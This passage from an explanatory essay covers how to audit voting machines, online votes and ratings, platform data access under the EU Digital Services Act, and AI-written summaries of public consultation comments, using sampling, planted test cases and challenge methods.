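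Wallach replies that if the test scripts resemble real voters, software that alters 1% of real votes will also alter about 1% of test votes, however it chooses which votes to change. He would base the scripts on past ballots, the machines' activity logs and usability experiments. This answers the objection about numbers, but the scripts still have to be realistic, and software running on the machines can observe voters more closely than auditors legally can.

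The two sides agree more about small contests. Voters in Baytown, a city in Harris County, cast about 9,000 votes on its local questions. Wallach calculates that if software altered 400 of them, 300 tests spread across the county would have only a 10% chance of detecting the change. He suggests sending extra auditors to places where the stakes are high or where an unusual number of voters ask for a replacement ballot.

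Voters' requests for replacement ballots are a weak signal of changed votes in most places. Stark and Xie assume that 7% of affected voters notice a change and that 0.5% of voters request a new ballot even when nothing is wrong. Under those assumptions, detecting changes that could overturn a 1-point margin, with false alarms and missed detections both held to 5%, would require at least 451,000 voters. If 25% noticed, it would require about 37,000. The median turnout in the 6,405 jurisdictions with data was 4,470. Anyone could also legally trigger a false alarm by encouraging people to ask for new ballots.

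Even when a test detects an attack, it doesn't show who won the election. Wallach would treat the attack like a hurricane or flood on election day, and have the authorities rerun the election if the outcome was in doubt.

### Letting voters challenge the machine

Some voting systems encrypt each vote, which lets officials publish all the encrypted votes without revealing anybody's choice. A voter can find her encrypted vote on the list but can't read it, so she needs another way to know that the machine encrypted the right name. *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) proposes letting her challenge the machine.

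The machine encrypts a voter's choices and gives her the encrypted vote, which it can no longer change. She then decides whether to cast that vote or challenge it. If she challenges it, the system has to reveal the contents, the vote doesn't count, and she starts again. Benaloh and colleagues stress that the machine must not be able to predict which votes people will challenge.

A small number of challenges can protect everyone. Suppose that 100,000 people vote, the machine alters 250 votes, and people unpredictably challenge 2% of all encrypted votes. The chance that nobody challenges any of the altered votes is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. A challenged vote doesn't count, so it needn't be secret, and a witness can watch somebody enter it.

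The protection is weaker for any one person. *OpenVoting* (2019) points out that a voter can never open the vote she casts, so she gets no direct proof that it was right. A machine that can guess which voters are unlikely to challenge it could cheat only them. *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* (2023) treats this as a game in which the voter picks a round to cast her vote and the machine picks a round to cheat. She catches the machine if it cheats before she casts, but it succeeds if it picks the same round. A voter who always challenges exactly once therefore gains nothing, because the machine can predict when she will cast.

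Many voters don't look at a printout, and a challenge takes more effort. So election officials or party volunteers would probably have to make many of the challenges.

### What takes the place of the paper ballot online

On most websites, the company's database is the only complete record of the votes. Anyone who can alter the database can alter both the result and the evidence for it, so the result isn't software independent. Outsiders have several partial substitutes for an independent record.

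| Method | What it can detect | Access needed | Who must be trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing the result | A total or ranking that doesn't follow from the published inputs | All the inputs and the exact rule | The platform, to publish every input unaltered |
| Test accounts | Missing votes, or different treatment of similar accounts | Permission or ability to run accounts | The auditors, to run fair tests and report them honestly |
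| Data donated by users | What real people saw on their screens | Volunteers and recording software | Volunteers, and whoever stores their data |
| Comparison across platforms | A score that is out of line with other sites | Public scores for the same items | The other platforms |
| Planted test cases | The share of known changes that a monitor catches | Permission to add cases, or a copy of the data | Whoever chooses the cases |

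Recomputing a result is the most exact method, and outsiders can do it for Community Notes because it publishes its code and ratings. But recomputing checks only the arithmetic. If coordinated accounts submitted some of the ratings, or the platform deleted some before publishing the rest, outsiders would still reproduce the published result.

Benaloh and Jones's election method checks whether votes were recorded correctly by comparing a sample of records with the original ballots. A website could similarly ask randomly chosen users whether its published record matches the vote they remember casting. If 300 people checked and none found an error, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. This would not expose coordinated accounts, because the person controlling them would confirm that the site had recorded every false vote correctly.

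An auditor can do live testing online by voting from test accounts, and the chance of including an altered vote is calculated the same way. If a site secretly discards 1% of votes at random, an auditor who casts 300 test votes has a 95% chance of losing at least one. She can see the loss only if the site displays an exact count, which vote fuzzing would prevent, or lets her look up the stored vote.

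The main objection to live testing also applies here. Stark and Xie warn that a system could detect a test and behave correctly only while it runs, which they call a "Dieselgate" attack after the Volkswagen cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. A platform could do the same by detecting accounts used only for testing.

Donated data avoid that problem because they come from people using the site normally. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used to rearrange feeds on X could read each feed as it arrived, and similar software could record it. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and their recordings may contain friends' posts. The recordings also lack the posts that the ranking left out, so they are better evidence that two groups received different feeds than of why.

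Comparing ratings across platforms needs the least cooperation. It exposed the inflated hotel scores on Booking.com, but it would miss a fake reviewer who posted on every site. It can also raise false alarms, because two sites may attract different customers.

Planted test cases check the monitor rather than the votes, ratings or rankings themselves. Somebody creates changes, keeps a sealed list of them as the independent record, and counts how many the monitor flags. NATO StratCom COE did this with purchased engagement. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented Telegram channels to a copy of real data, which deceived nobody. If a monitor flags 30 of 50 planted cases, its detection rate on similar cases is probably between about 46% and 74%. Measuring the false alarm rate requires genuine cases as well. If the planted cases are clumsier than real manipulation, the measured detection rate will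 be too high.

### Researcher access under EU law

Outsiders can check more if a platform has to give them its internal data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires this of very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The law gives researchers two routes to platform data. The first lets them ask a platform directly for data that are already public on its site, such as posts and view counts. For this route, they must be independent of commercial interests and study risks to society that the law covers, including risks to elections. The second lets them get data that the public can't see. It opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

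For internal data, researchers apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. They must have a link to a research organisation, disclose their funding, explain why they need the data, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision, which gives Ireland's regulator a large role. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

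Researchers may struggle to get platform data even when they have a legal right to it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

Internal data could show what no outside test can, such as whether the stored votes match the displayed total or whether several accounts share a device. But the platform supplies the data, so researchers who suspect the platform itself would need test votes or donated recordings to check whether the files are complete. The process is also too slow to stop manipulation during a short poll, and it doesn't cover small sites.

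### Auditing an AI summary

Suppose a city asks residents about a new bus lane, receives 5,000 written comments, and has an AI model summarize them. If every comment comes from a real resident, a search for fake accounts will find nothing. The summary can still mislead, because the model combines the comments and may drop some views or exaggerate others.

The original comments can serve as the paper ballots, provided that someone other than the model's operator keeps a copy. If the model counts opinions, auditors can use the election method directly. The model labels each comment as for or against, and the city publishes the labels. If 62% are for and 38% against, the margin is 24 points, and comparing about 30 random comments with their labels would be enough to confirm the result at a 5% risk limit, as long as they match.

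Comments are harder to read than ballots, though. Lindeman and Stark's method assumes that each ballot has a correct interpretation and that officials settle in advance how to read it. Two careful readers may disagree about whether "fine, if they keep the parking" supports the bus lane. The audit would also confirm only which side was larger, so it would not reveal that the model had left out everything wheelchair users wrote about the kerb.

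A written summary has no vote margin, so auditors have to sample the comments and check whether the summary covers their points. If 4% of residents mentioned the kerb, a random sample of 100 comments would miss the issue less than 2% of the time. Auditors can also rerun the model on a copy of the comments in a different order, or with extra comments added for a minority view. If the summary changes with the order, or omits a view that the added comments have made common, the model is at fault. Outsiders need the exact instructions and the same version of the model to run these tests. They should also repeat each run, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs.

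*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected answers to ten public questions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 people rate AI-written summaries of the answers for qualities such as representativeness and neutrality. The study used these ratings to train a smaller model to predict human judgements, then applied it to summaries by 18 AI models. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions, though this result depends partly on how well the smaller model predicts human judgements.

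Ratings like these measure whether a summary seems fair, not whether people notice that a view is missing. A resident can look for her own point, much as a voter can check her own ballot. But a page that summarises 5,000 comments has to leave most of them out, so if hers is missing, she can't tell whether it was rare or the model ignored a hundred others like it. To measure detection, researchers could remove a common view from some summaries, leave it in others, and ask people who hold that view whether the summary includes what they wrote. The share who say it is missing would be the detection rate when the view was removed and the false alarm rate when it was left in.
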